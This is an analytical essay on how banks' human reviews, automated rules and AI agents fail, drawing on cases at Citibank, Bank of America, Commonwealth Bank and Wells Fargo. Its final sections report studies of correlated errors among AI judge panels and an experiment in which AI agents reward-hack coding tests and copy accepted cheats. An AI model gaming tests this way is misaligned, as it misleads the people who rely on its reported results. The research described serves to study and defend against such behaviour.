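At Citibank in 2020, the maker, the checker and the approver all held the same false belief about three boxes. Each looked at a screen that seemed to confirm it, and each could also take comfort from the others, so their three approvals gave little more protection than one.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given mistake with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in 1,000.

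Now suppose that 5% of mistakes appear on a screen so misleading that every reviewer misses them. Each reviewer still misses 10% of mistakes overall, so each must miss about 5.3% of the rest. If they miss those independently, the chance that all three miss a mistake is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5%.

| Number of reviewers | Missed per 1,000 mistakes, if reviewers err independently | Missed per 1,000 mistakes, if the screen misleads everyone 5% of the time |
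|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 50 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes, the second reviewer is useful, the third adds very little and the next three add nothing measurable. A bank that tested its reviewers one at a time could not tell whether they miss the same mistakes, because each reviewer misses 10% in both columns.

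A different kind of check, even a mediocre one, would catch many more mistakes than another reviewer. Suppose the bank also reconciles money sent with money owed, and this check misses 20% of mistakes for reasons unrelated to the screen. Of the 50 mistakes that get past the three reviewers, only 10 would also get past the reconciliation.

All three Citigroup errors were found this way. The checker in the Revlon case compared actual payments, the London trader opened a separate risk system, and the employee in 2024 looked at account balances. In two of the three cases, the person who found the error had earlier let it through.

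These cases show that the number of approvals is a poor measure of protection. Human approval may still be useful, since mistakes that a checker catches before a payment leaves rarely become public.

### Robo-signing: review that existed on paper

The Citigroup reviewers at least looked at what they were approving. After the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage companies had employees sign huge numbers of legal documents without reading them, a practice known as robo-signing. Many of the documents were affidavits, in which the signer swore to personal knowledge of the facts, and a court could rely on them when it decided whether a lender might take someone's home.

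The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) examined one of the largest of these operations. The bank's incomplete records showed 809,000 signed documents between October 2008 and September 2010. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. Over about 500 working days, 78,000 documents is roughly 156 a day, or one every three minutes for someone who does nothing else, and some signers had other jobs. Employees admitted signing during unrelated meetings, and one described working through stacks of paper 12 to 18 inches high.

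Many employees testified that they relied on a "system" to ensure the documents were accurate, but none could describe it well. A vice president told one manager that the information had already been verified and that she only had to find the sticky note marking where to sign. Staff in India were supposed to verify the amounts owed, but employees could not explain how. Quality control consisted largely of checking that the name and title stamps were straight and legible. The bank also judged employees partly by how many documents they processed.

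In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with Bank of America and four other mortgage companies. The settlement covered a range of foreclosure violations, so it does not measure the cost of unread affidavits alone. But it shows how losses can build up when reviewers sign without reading. An unread affidavit might do no harm if its figures happen to be right, but hundreds of thousands of them create a legal problem for the whole process, including the cases where the borrower was in default.

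The signers believed somebody else had done the checking, so they had little reason to think their own reading mattered. A bank could easily recreate this arrangement with an agent. If the agent prepares a file, another program marks it "verified" and an employee signs it, the record will show a human decision even if the employee didn't make one.

### When the person is approving an agent's work

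Two well-known problems could weaken human review of AI. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other available information contradicts it. *Approval fatigue* sets in when approval requests are so frequent, and so rarely matter, that people begin to approve them by habit.

Both problems are recognisable in the cases above, although none involved an AI agent. The London trader trusted one wrong number on a screen that also showed the right one, and the foreclosure staff trusted a system they had never seen. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could easily "click through" the pop-ups. These examples cannot show how often a person would miss an agent's mistake.

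Agents could make reviewer fatigue worse by working faster. If an agent requests approval for 1,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the bank needs more than 33 hours of review every day, the work of about four full-time employees. A single full-time reviewer would have less than 30 seconds for each action. The bank would do better to let the agent take small, reversible steps alone and save the reviewer's time for payments above a certain size, changes to customers' details and anything it cannot undo.

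What reviewers see matters as much as how often they review. The Revlon approver had an email saying that the principal would go to the wash account. Its author believed this, but the email described what the team intended rather than what Flexcube was about to do. An agent's summary of its own plan has the same weakness, and may be better written and so more convincing. The approval screen should use data from the payment system to show how much money will leave the bank, from which account, and to whom.

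An agent might have done better than Citibank's staff in one respect. All three people got the instructions wrong, although the correct ones were in the manual. An agent that checked the manual each time would have had a good chance of setting all three boxes, provided the manual was up to date and the agent could find the right page.

### When AI models check one another

A bank that cannot afford enough human reviewers may use a second AI model to check the first. Whether this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, which researchers have begun to measure.

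*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

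Buying the second model from another supplier helps less than one might hope. On the first leaderboard, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same supplier gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than models from different suppliers. On the second, sharing a supplier added about seven points, as did sharing a basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

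Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the correct one, and the researchers will count it as a shared error. Exam questions are also very different from payments, and today's models are much better than those in the study. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the results give no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be more varied.

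Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine leading models from seven families judged the same 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item should have fooled all nine. In fact 51 did. Kohli converted the overlap into a number of "effective votes", the number of truly independent judges that would carry the same information:

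effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With a measured correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

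The obvious remedy is to add a different kind of check, like the reconciliation at Citibank. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested this by replacing one of seven AI judges with a signal from a separate verification procedure. In the larger of its two experiments, the number of effective votes did not measurably change, but the panel became more accurate. Accuracy rose most, by more than ten percentage points, where the judges had split four to three.

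That result supports using different kinds of check. But a single vote can change the outcome only when a panel is split, and Citibank's three reviewers all wrongly approved the payment. A bank would do better to let the separate check veto any payment where the amount leaving the bank does not match the amount due, however many reviewers have approved it.

A bank can also misjudge how well its agents perform if it uses AI judges to grade them. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. A bank that uses a stronger model to grade a cheaper agent will therefore probably underestimate the agent's error rate, unless people check a sample of the grades against the correct results.

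### A reviewer that does not tire

Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that a model can read all 711 warnings, compare every field on the screen and check the last affidavit of the day as carefully as the first. This would have been a real improvement for robo-signing, where many failures came from the volume of documents. A model with access to the loan records could have checked the interest calculations that employees signed without reading.

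Suppose an AI reviewer makes none of the individual slips that people make, but the misleading screen still fools it. With the invented figures in the table, it would miss 50 mistakes in 1,000, half as many as one human reviewer and about as many as three together. Using it could save a bank a good deal of money. But a second copy of the model would add nothing, because the screen would make it miss the same 50 mistakes.

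The AI reviewer may also have some of the same blind spots as the agent it checks, which a human reviewer might not share. People and models probably make different mistakes often enough that using both is helpful, but only if the person forms a view before seeing the model's decision. An employee who first sees "approved by AI" is in much the same position as the manager with the sticky note.

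## Bank of America and Commonwealth Bank: one wrong rule applied to thousands of customers

In 2020 and 2021 Bank of America used an automated filter to reject about 188,000 reports of unauthorised payments without investigating them. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a software search that lacked one code left 53,506 large cash deposits unreported, some for almost three years.

Bank of America's customers knew something was wrong as soon as they couldn't use their money. Commonwealth Bank's error didn't inconvenience anyone who was likely to complain, and the bank found it only when a government agency asked about two missing reports.

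### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, 12 US states paid unemployment benefits through prepaid debit cards issued by Bank of America. When a cardholder reported an unauthorised payment, the law required the bank to investigate. Until September 2020, its staff might compare the place of the transaction with the customer's home, check cash machine footage or contact the customer. *Consent Order* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes what happened next. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

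Reports rose sharply in the summer of 2020. On 28 September the bank began screening them with a new filter that used three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, refused the claim and froze the account. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* described the indicators as a "simple set of flags" with a low bar for a freeze.

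Such a rule flags claims easily partly because of how it combines its indicators. Suppose each of three indicators wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, independently of the others. A rule that requires only one indicator will wrongly flag about 14% of honest claims, while a rule that requires two will wrongly flag less than 1%. The stricter rule would also miss more fraud, so a bank has to weigh wrongly flagged claims against missed fraud.

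Customers with frozen accounts could not withdraw their benefits or receive new ones, so someone who reported a theft could lose access to their remaining money. Some customers went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

In an internal presentation from September 2020, Bank of America acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some honest claims.

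The bank also made the mistakes hard to undo. In California, it generally told customers with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which had answered and resolved only 1% of incoming calls that August. The bank had not told the department about the filter, and its letters refusing claims did not mention the freeze. It also applied the filter to more than 11,000 older claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

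In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. On 8 June 2021 it stopped relying on the filter alone.

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million and ordered it to compensate customers (OCC, 2022). Under the CFPB's order, the bank had to repay the transfers it had wrongly refused to cover and add a lump sum for the time customers spent without their accounts. An independent administrator would consider claims for larger losses. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* put the harm to cardholders at hundreds of millions of dollars. A bank spokesperson pointed to the states' responsibility for the programme, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account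 Freezing*.

Investigating the claims would probably have been much cheaper than paying the fines. If each of the 188,000 reports had taken an hour, the bank would have needed roughly 150 extra employees for the eight months. At $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $10 million, less than a twentieth of the fines. Hiring and training them during a pandemic would have been difficult, but even at several times this estimate, investigating would have cost less than the fines.

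### Commonwealth Bank's missing reports

Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced deposit machines that counted cash and immediately credited it to an account. Its software searched the machines' records for two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013, and sent AUSTRAC a report whenever the cash reached the threshold. The bank tested this process at launch.

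A month later, the bank learned that its online banking site was showing an error message for some cash deposits. It dealt with the message in November 2012 by giving certain deposits a new code, 5000, but nobody added that code to the search. From 5 November the software reported none of the large deposits with that code. The bank and AUSTRAC agreed on these facts in a statement attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

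In August 2015 the bank reported a suspicious customer to AUSTRAC and mentioned two large deposits at the machines. AUSTRAC could not find the routine reports for those deposits and asked the bank about them. The bank then traced the fault and by 24 September had filed all 53,506 missing reports, which covered A$624.7 million.

The bank failed to send about 95% of the reports due for the machines, but the missing reports equalled only 2.3% of the number it sent AUSTRAC in the period, so its total would have looked almost normal. A monthly comparison of the machines' large deposits with the reports sent for them would have exposed the fault almost immediately. The trend in the machines' reports would have been a poor guide, because the machines were new and had no normal level for comparison.

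The bank had a similar fault in its monitoring for suspicious activity. In October 2012 it merged data from two systems and left blank a field that should have marked accounts as personal or commercial. Some monitoring rules depended on that field, so they did not work as intended for 778,370 accounts, and nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored. The bank discovered the error in June 2014 and corrected the code that September, but took until October 2015 to fill in the field for every affected account.

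In June 2018 the bank agreed to pay A$700 million, subject to court approval. The Federal Court of Australia approved the sum in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), which shows how the parties reached it. The late reports accounted for A$125 million and the monitoring fault for A$100 million. The other A$475 million was for failures that coding errors don't explain, such as launching the machines without assessing how criminals might use them. Australia's banking supervisor separately made the bank hold more capital.

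When software repeats one error thousands of times, the way the law groups the breaches can matter more than their number. In 2017, Commonwealth Bank suggested that its late reports might count as one course of conduct because they came from "the same systems error", according to iTnews' *CBA blames coding error for alleged money laundering*. The court accepted a single penalty for them, equal to about A$2,300 a report. The maximum for each breach was at least A$11 million, so the penalty for 53,506 separate breaches could in theory have exceeded A$500 billion.

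### Why silence lasts longer than complaints

The two banks' records contain four faults of this kind, because Bank of America's freezes also failed for a time.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Who was likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America rejected claims on the filter's results alone | More than 8 months | Customers, quickly |
| Bank of America did not freeze flagged accounts as it intended | 2 months | The bank |
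| Commonwealth Bank did not report large deposits | Almost 3 years | The bank or AUSTRAC |
| Commonwealth Bank did not fully monitor 778,370 accounts | Almost 3 years | The bank |

A wrong action usually harms someone, and that person's complaint can help the bank detect the error sooner if the bank has a workable way to receive it. Bank of America took these reports only by phone, and from September to December 2020 callers waited more than an hour on average to reach the team that could accept one. The bank had also just classed the callers' claims as unfounded, so a complaint about the filter could easily look like another attempt at fraud. Until March 2021, it made exceptions in California only for hardship cases that reached its executives through politicians, lawyers or the press.

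When a bank's system fails to take a required action, there may be no victim who notices and complains. Customers whose accounts Bank of America failed to freeze had no reason to call, and a money launderer has no reason to ask about a deposit the bank failed to report. The bank has to find these omissions itself by comparing what its systems did with what they should have done, which it can do without first suspecting a fault.

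Omissions can also take years to appear in a loss database. Commonwealth Bank lost no money when its software failed to send a report. It set aside A$375 million for the case in the second half of 2017 and raised that to A$700 million in the following half-year. Its loss record would therefore show an occurrence in 2012, a discovery in 2015 and a cost in 2017 and 2018. A bank whose AI agent has skipped a required step for two years without anyone noticing could have no recorded losses.

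The eventual cost of a fault has little to do with its size. Commonwealth Bank needed only to add one code to a search to fix its fault, but the law required it to warn the police about suspicious money, and those warnings become less useful as the money moves on. Of the late reports, 1,656 concerned transactions connected with money-laundering syndicates or accounts linked to investigations of them. Bank of America's filter probably took little effort to build, but people's ability to pay their rent depended on it. Both banks bore only a small part of the harm until regulators stepped in.

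### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

Wrong information can go unnoticed even when a bank gives it directly to customers. In *DRN-5671811*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, considered a script that Barclays staff read to people opening certain products. Barclays agreed that the script contained an error, which the complainant said had been there for ten years. He had spotted it at once, so the ombudsman found that it had not misled him and awarded nothing, though other customers may have believed it.

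A chatbot can also give many customers the same wrong answer, and they are more likely to complain if the error was in their favor. A customer wrongly told that a fee does not apply will object when the bank charges it, but one wrongly told that they cannot have a refund may never ask again.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, but another page on the website said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's words. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, rejected that argument, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers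 need not check one part against another.

The award was C$812.02, including interest and fees. No bank would record a loss that small on its own, but if 10,000 customers had relied on the same answer and suffered the same loss, the damages before interest and fees would have come to C$6.5 million. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling is not evidence about language models. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a company can exclude liability in its terms, because Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but did not produce the relevant part.

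In a more recent case before the Dutch complaints body Kifid (2026), the online bank bunq won because it could show what its chatbot had said. A customer wanted to stop a dubious company from taking money from her account. The chatbot suggested either blocking the company or moving her balance to a savings account, and she moved it. The savings account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and she could not fully use her money for about two and a half months. She claimed €8,159.66.

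Kifid rejected the claim because the chat log showed that bunq's bot had told her, immediately after its suggestion, that she had two withdrawals left that month. In the Air Canada case, the correct information was on another page rather than in the same conversation. Kifid also held that this was not automated decision-making, because the customer had chosen to move the money herself. A bank whose agent moved the money on its own initiative could not rely on that reasoning.

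Regulators are asking for more than accurate logs. The Dutch data-protection and consumer authorities told organisations to let customers talk to a human employee and to ensure that chatbots do not give incorrect, evasive or misleading information (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP and ACM*, 2025). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) described courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invent.

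Large US banks are also changing their terms to make customers fully liable for transfers that AI assistants get wrong, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). A bank would still have to investigate in good faith when a customer reported an unauthorised transfer, the duty the CFPB found Bank of America had neglected.

Complaints may also become a less useful warning. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported in its response to the Mills Review that some people now use AI to write long, incoherent submissions that cite nonexistent laws and decisions. A bank that receives many such letters could miss a genuine complaint that reveals a fault affecting many customers.

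### When AI decides on a loan or a claim

Applicants know when they have been refused a loan, but unfair treatment may show up only in the figures for thousands of applicants. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had not tested the models for unequal effects on different groups and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

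One alleged problem was a variable that recorded the average default rate at an applicant's college. It was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically rejected some people because of their immigration status, and it allegedly sent rejected applicants inaccurate reasons, which would have left them little chance of discovering the real ones.

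Earnest had used such models since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The case shows that a model can turn the uneven habits of many loan officers into one consistent rule, though, given that date, it does not show how a language model would treat applicants. A language model that learns from a bank's past decisions could do the same and also write a fluent explanation that has little to do with why it refused the loan.

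An agent might still have treated Bank of America's customers better than the filter did. The CFPB objected that the bank relied on the filter and ignored all other information, and its order bars the bank from rejecting these claims solely on the results of an automated fraud filter. An agent could have done much of the investigation that the bank abandoned, such as comparing locations, reading earlier transactions and messaging the customer. This would have been a large improvement, provided the agent could pass doubtful cases to a person and customers could challenge the result. An agent told to refuse any claim that met one of three indicators would have done no better than the filter and cost more.

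### When an agent sorts money-laundering alerts

Banks' monitoring software produces many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Commonwealth Bank handled about 234,000 alerts between 2012 and 2017 and filed just over 44,000 reports of suspicious matters. Reading the alerts that lead to no report takes a lot of staff time, so it is attractive to hand the work to an agent. But if an agent wrongly closes an alert, the mistake can go unnoticed, as the missing code did, because the customer doesn't complain and the authorities don't know that a report is missing.

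People can also apply one wrong rule to many cases. Commonwealth Bank's monitoring team had a policy of not reporting a customer again if it had reported similar activity within the previous three months. The team wrongly believed this was lawful. The bank admitted 40 breaches from the policy, and the parties put the penalty for them at A$55 million. An agent with the same instruction would have followed it more consistently than the staff did. An agent that also had access to the law might have questioned the instruction, but a bank can't rely on that.

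To find wrongly closed alerts, a bank has to recheck some of the closed ones. Suppose an agent closes 50,000 alerts a year and 250 of them, or 0.5%, should have become reports. If employees recheck 200 at random, they have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. They need to recheck about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A single fault that causes many mistakes is easier to find if the bank samples each type of alert separately. Suppose all 250 mistakes are among 300 alerts about one new kind of deposit. A reviewer who opens two of these alerts has about a 97% chance of finding a mistake. Commonwealth Bank's missing code affected nearly all the large deposits at its machines, so a very small sample of those deposits would have been enough to find the fault.

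The bank should repeat the test after every change. Commonwealth Bank's reporting worked when the machines launched but failed six months later, after the bank fixed a different problem. An agent's behaviour can change when the bank updates the model, rewrites the agent's instructions or edits a document the agent reads. If the bank runs a few invented cases through the live process and checks that each produces the required report, it can find a failure without waiting for AUSTRAC to ask.

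### What tests of these systems need to measure

Some figures measure how customers feel about chatbots rather than whether the answers are right. FF News' *AI Chatbots in Banking Apps Resolve Blocked Payments Just 11%* (2026) reported a study by DECTA, a payments company, that combined a survey of 1,506 people with 159,600 reviews of ten European banking and payment apps. Chatbots resolved 11.4% of payment problems. Half of users had to go to a human employee, and 14.9% said the chatbot never resolved their problem.

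These results are a poor measure of accuracy. Customers who had trouble are more likely to write reviews, and a chatbot that correctly refers a blocked payment to an employee counts as a failure. A convincing wrong answer may even count as a success until the customer discovers the error. The study suggests that many chatbots lack the permissions to fix a payment. If banks grant those permissions, chatbots will solve more problems in the chat, but their mistakes will cost more.

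Accuracy tests also have to allow for answers that vary. Bank of America's filter gave the same result each time it received the same facts, but a language model may answer the same question correctly only most of the time. If a chatbot misstates a fee in 3% of conversations, an employee who investigates a complaint by asking the same question five times has an 86% chance of seeing five correct answers. The employee could then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the customer misunderstood.

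A test for bias needs to separate unequal treatment from this kind of inconsistency. A bank could submit 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnic group. If 30 decisions change and 15 go against each group, the model is inconsistent but the test gives no sign of bias. If 25 of the 30 go against one group, bias is the likely explanation, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 3,000 tests.

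Passing this test would not rule out the problem alleged at Earnest. Changing an applicant's name does not change their college, so the test would not detect a variable that penalises people through their college. The bank also needs to compare approval rates and loan terms across groups of real applicants, and to check whether each variable that widens the gap between groups is necessary.

### One fault can be easier to correct

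One argument for automation is that a central fault is much easier to correct than thousands of separate human errors, and Commonwealth Bank's record supports it. Once the bank knew about the missing code, it searched for every affected deposit and filed all the reports in about six weeks. The bank also admitted 149 failures to report suspicious matters on time. These mostly came from staff misunderstanding the law, and in 51 of the cases the bank never filed a report.

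A correction to software also lasts. If a bank retrains 1,000 employees, some will forget and others will leave, but a corrected rule applies to every customer from then on. If an AI agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces, and the bank can fix those mistakes everywhere at once, customers could be considerably better off.

The benefit depends on how soon the bank finds the fault and whether it acts. Commonwealth Bank took 16 months to repair its account monitoring after discovering the error. Bank of America could identify the 11,000 claims it had reversed, but until at least December 2021 it corrected them only when customers asked. A late correction also cannot undo an eviction or stop money that has already left the country.

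Mistakes by a language model may also be harder to trace. Every deposit that Commonwealth Bank had failed to report carried the code 5000, so one search could find them all. A chatbot might misstate a savings limit in hundreds of ways, and only to customers who worded their question a certain way. If the bank has kept the conversations, it can use another model to check them all for likely errors, which staff can then review. But it will have to wait for customers to report the errors if it has kept only a note that each query was "resolved".

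## Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts: meeting the target without doing the job

Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of employees at Wells Fargo, another large American bank, tried to meet their sales targets by opening millions of accounts and other products that customers had not authorised. These employees broke the rules themselves, whereas at Bank of America and Commonwealth Bank, software applied a wrong rule.

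AI agents sometimes do something similar. Developers train and evaluate them against measures, such as whether the code an agent writes passes a set of tests, and an agent may satisfy the measure without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### A target that honest selling could not meet

Wells Fargo told investors that its strength was "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. It published the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. Its branch network, the Community Bank, turned this strategy into sales targets for every region, branch and employee.

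Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated after the scandal broke. According to their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), managers called the sales targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Head office ranked regions and districts against one another, and some managers phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Many employees also believed they could lose their jobs if they fell short.

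Some employees sold people accounts they did not need. Others opened accounts in customers' names by forging signatures or using details the bank already held. The bank admitted this in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which settled the criminal investigation in 2020.

False sales also made the next target harder to reach, because managers set each year's target by adding growth to the previous year's total. Suppose a branch makes 1,000 real sales and 100 false ones, and its target then rises by 5% a year. If real sales stay at 1,000, the branch needs 155 false sales the next year and about 213 the year after. Over those two years, a rise of about 10% in the target more than doubles the number of false sales needed to meet it.

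### Employees learned to pass the checks

Wells Fargo checked the quality of its sales by tracking how many new accounts customers put money into, since an empty account might be one that nobody wanted. It tied some pay to the result. Employees responded with "simulated funding", moving a customer's money from an existing account into the new one or briefly depositing their own.

The bank also surveyed customers by phone, so some employees entered false numbers to prevent the calls. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 phone numbers. In Arizona, the regional head told a manager to aim for the minimum funding rate of 87.5%, because insisting on 100% would reduce sales.

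These checks relied on information that employees could change. The Department of Justice found millions of customer accounts with a Wells Fargo email address, a generic phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. After the scandal, Wells Fargo began emailing customers automatically when someone opened an account in their name. This is a better check, but only if the seller cannot edit the customer's email address.

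### How the practice spread

Employees took the methods with them when they changed branches. One East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that a debit card "came with" an account. Within branches, employees learned from colleagues and former managers how to manipulate customers' details.

Explicit orders from senior managers seem to have been rare. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations, and only nine accused a district manager of directing misconduct. The files were not a random sample, so the count is only a rough guide. Orders may not have been necessary, because employees could see whom the bank rewarded. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, held up Arizona's regional head as a model, and other regional leaders went to study the Arizona head's methods.

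### How managers read the warning signs

Wells Fargo had early warnings. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of "gaming", the bank's word for manipulating sales, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

In 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of Community Bank employees each year for breaking sales rules. He took this as good news, reasoning that the other 99% were behaving properly. Wells Fargo's directors later pointed out that the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and that the dismissals accumulated from year to year.

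The figure means little without knowing roughly what share of offenders the bank caught. If it caught half of them each year, 2% of employees were breaking the rules, compared with 20% if it caught one in twenty. According to Paul, Weiss' *OCC Takes Unprecedented Enforcement Actions Against Eight Former Wells Fargo Executives* (2020), the OCC alleged that the bank's monitoring referred only the most extreme 0.01% or 0.05% of offenders for investigation, or between 3 and 18 people a month. Most dismissals must have started with something else, such as a complaint.

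Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, disputes that the problem was unusual. She told American Banker (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*) that 5,300 dismissals over five years was fewer than one per branch per year. In its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the OCC found her controls ineffective and fined her $10 million, but it dropped the fine later that year in a settlement. The number of unauthorised accounts is uncertain. The 3.5 million figure is a consultant's estimate of "potentially unauthorized" accounts, and lawyers for former executives have criticised the method.

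The bank's headline cross-selling measure, the number of products per household, would not have revealed the problem. When the directors' consultants removed every unfunded or suspect account they had identified, the figure of about six never fell by more than 0.04, or less than 1%.

### What it cost

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million, with $100 million going to the CFPB, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to Los Angeles (Goodwin, 2016). In February 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion to the Department of Justice and the SEC, including $500 million for investors.

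The two settlements were roughly 1,600 times as large as the fees charged to customers. The bank's own analysis, which the CFPB (2016) cited, identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised. About 85,000 of them had incurred fees of about $2 million in total, or $24 an account. Fees understate the harm, since employees also misused customers' identities and damaged some credit ratings. As at Commonwealth Bank, little of this would have reached the loss record until lawyers and regulators became involved.

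In 2018 the Federal Reserve also barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). It lifted the cap in June 2025, after more than seven years (Federal Reserve, 2025). The cap may have cost the bank more than the settlements did, but the lost income would not appear in its loss record.

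### AI agents that copy a cheat

The directors' account suggests three conditions that let the misconduct grow: a target that people could not meet honestly, checks they could fool, and colleagues who succeeded by cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) created similar conditions for AI agents in 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments covered six leading models and 20,111 agents, each agent being one session in which a model submitted work.

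The agents received programming problems with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer that test required.

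In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

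The record had an even larger effect when it included a cheat that had been accepted. Of the agents that saw one, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Punishing the cheat only partly discouraged copying. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat may discourage copying, but it also shows other agents a method that works. Wells Fargo had a similar problem when it dismissed thousands of people, because their remaining colleagues still knew how to fake a sale.

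Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, because Vaid did not assign the later cheaters at random. An agent and its neighbour might both cheat because they face the same difficulty.

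Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings in the networks. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

The habit of cheating was also fairly easy to break by switching to a fresh agent. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A bank could therefore limit the spread of cheating by starting new sessions often and controlling which past work its agents can read.

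### Agents have no bonus to earn

Wells Fargo's employees feared dismissal and could earn bonuses. When investigators asked why they had cheated, they mentioned pressure far more often than money, though pressure is also the more flattering excuse. An AI agent has no job or salary, so its behaviour needs a different explanation.

Training may produce something that works like a motive. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated "grader" scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

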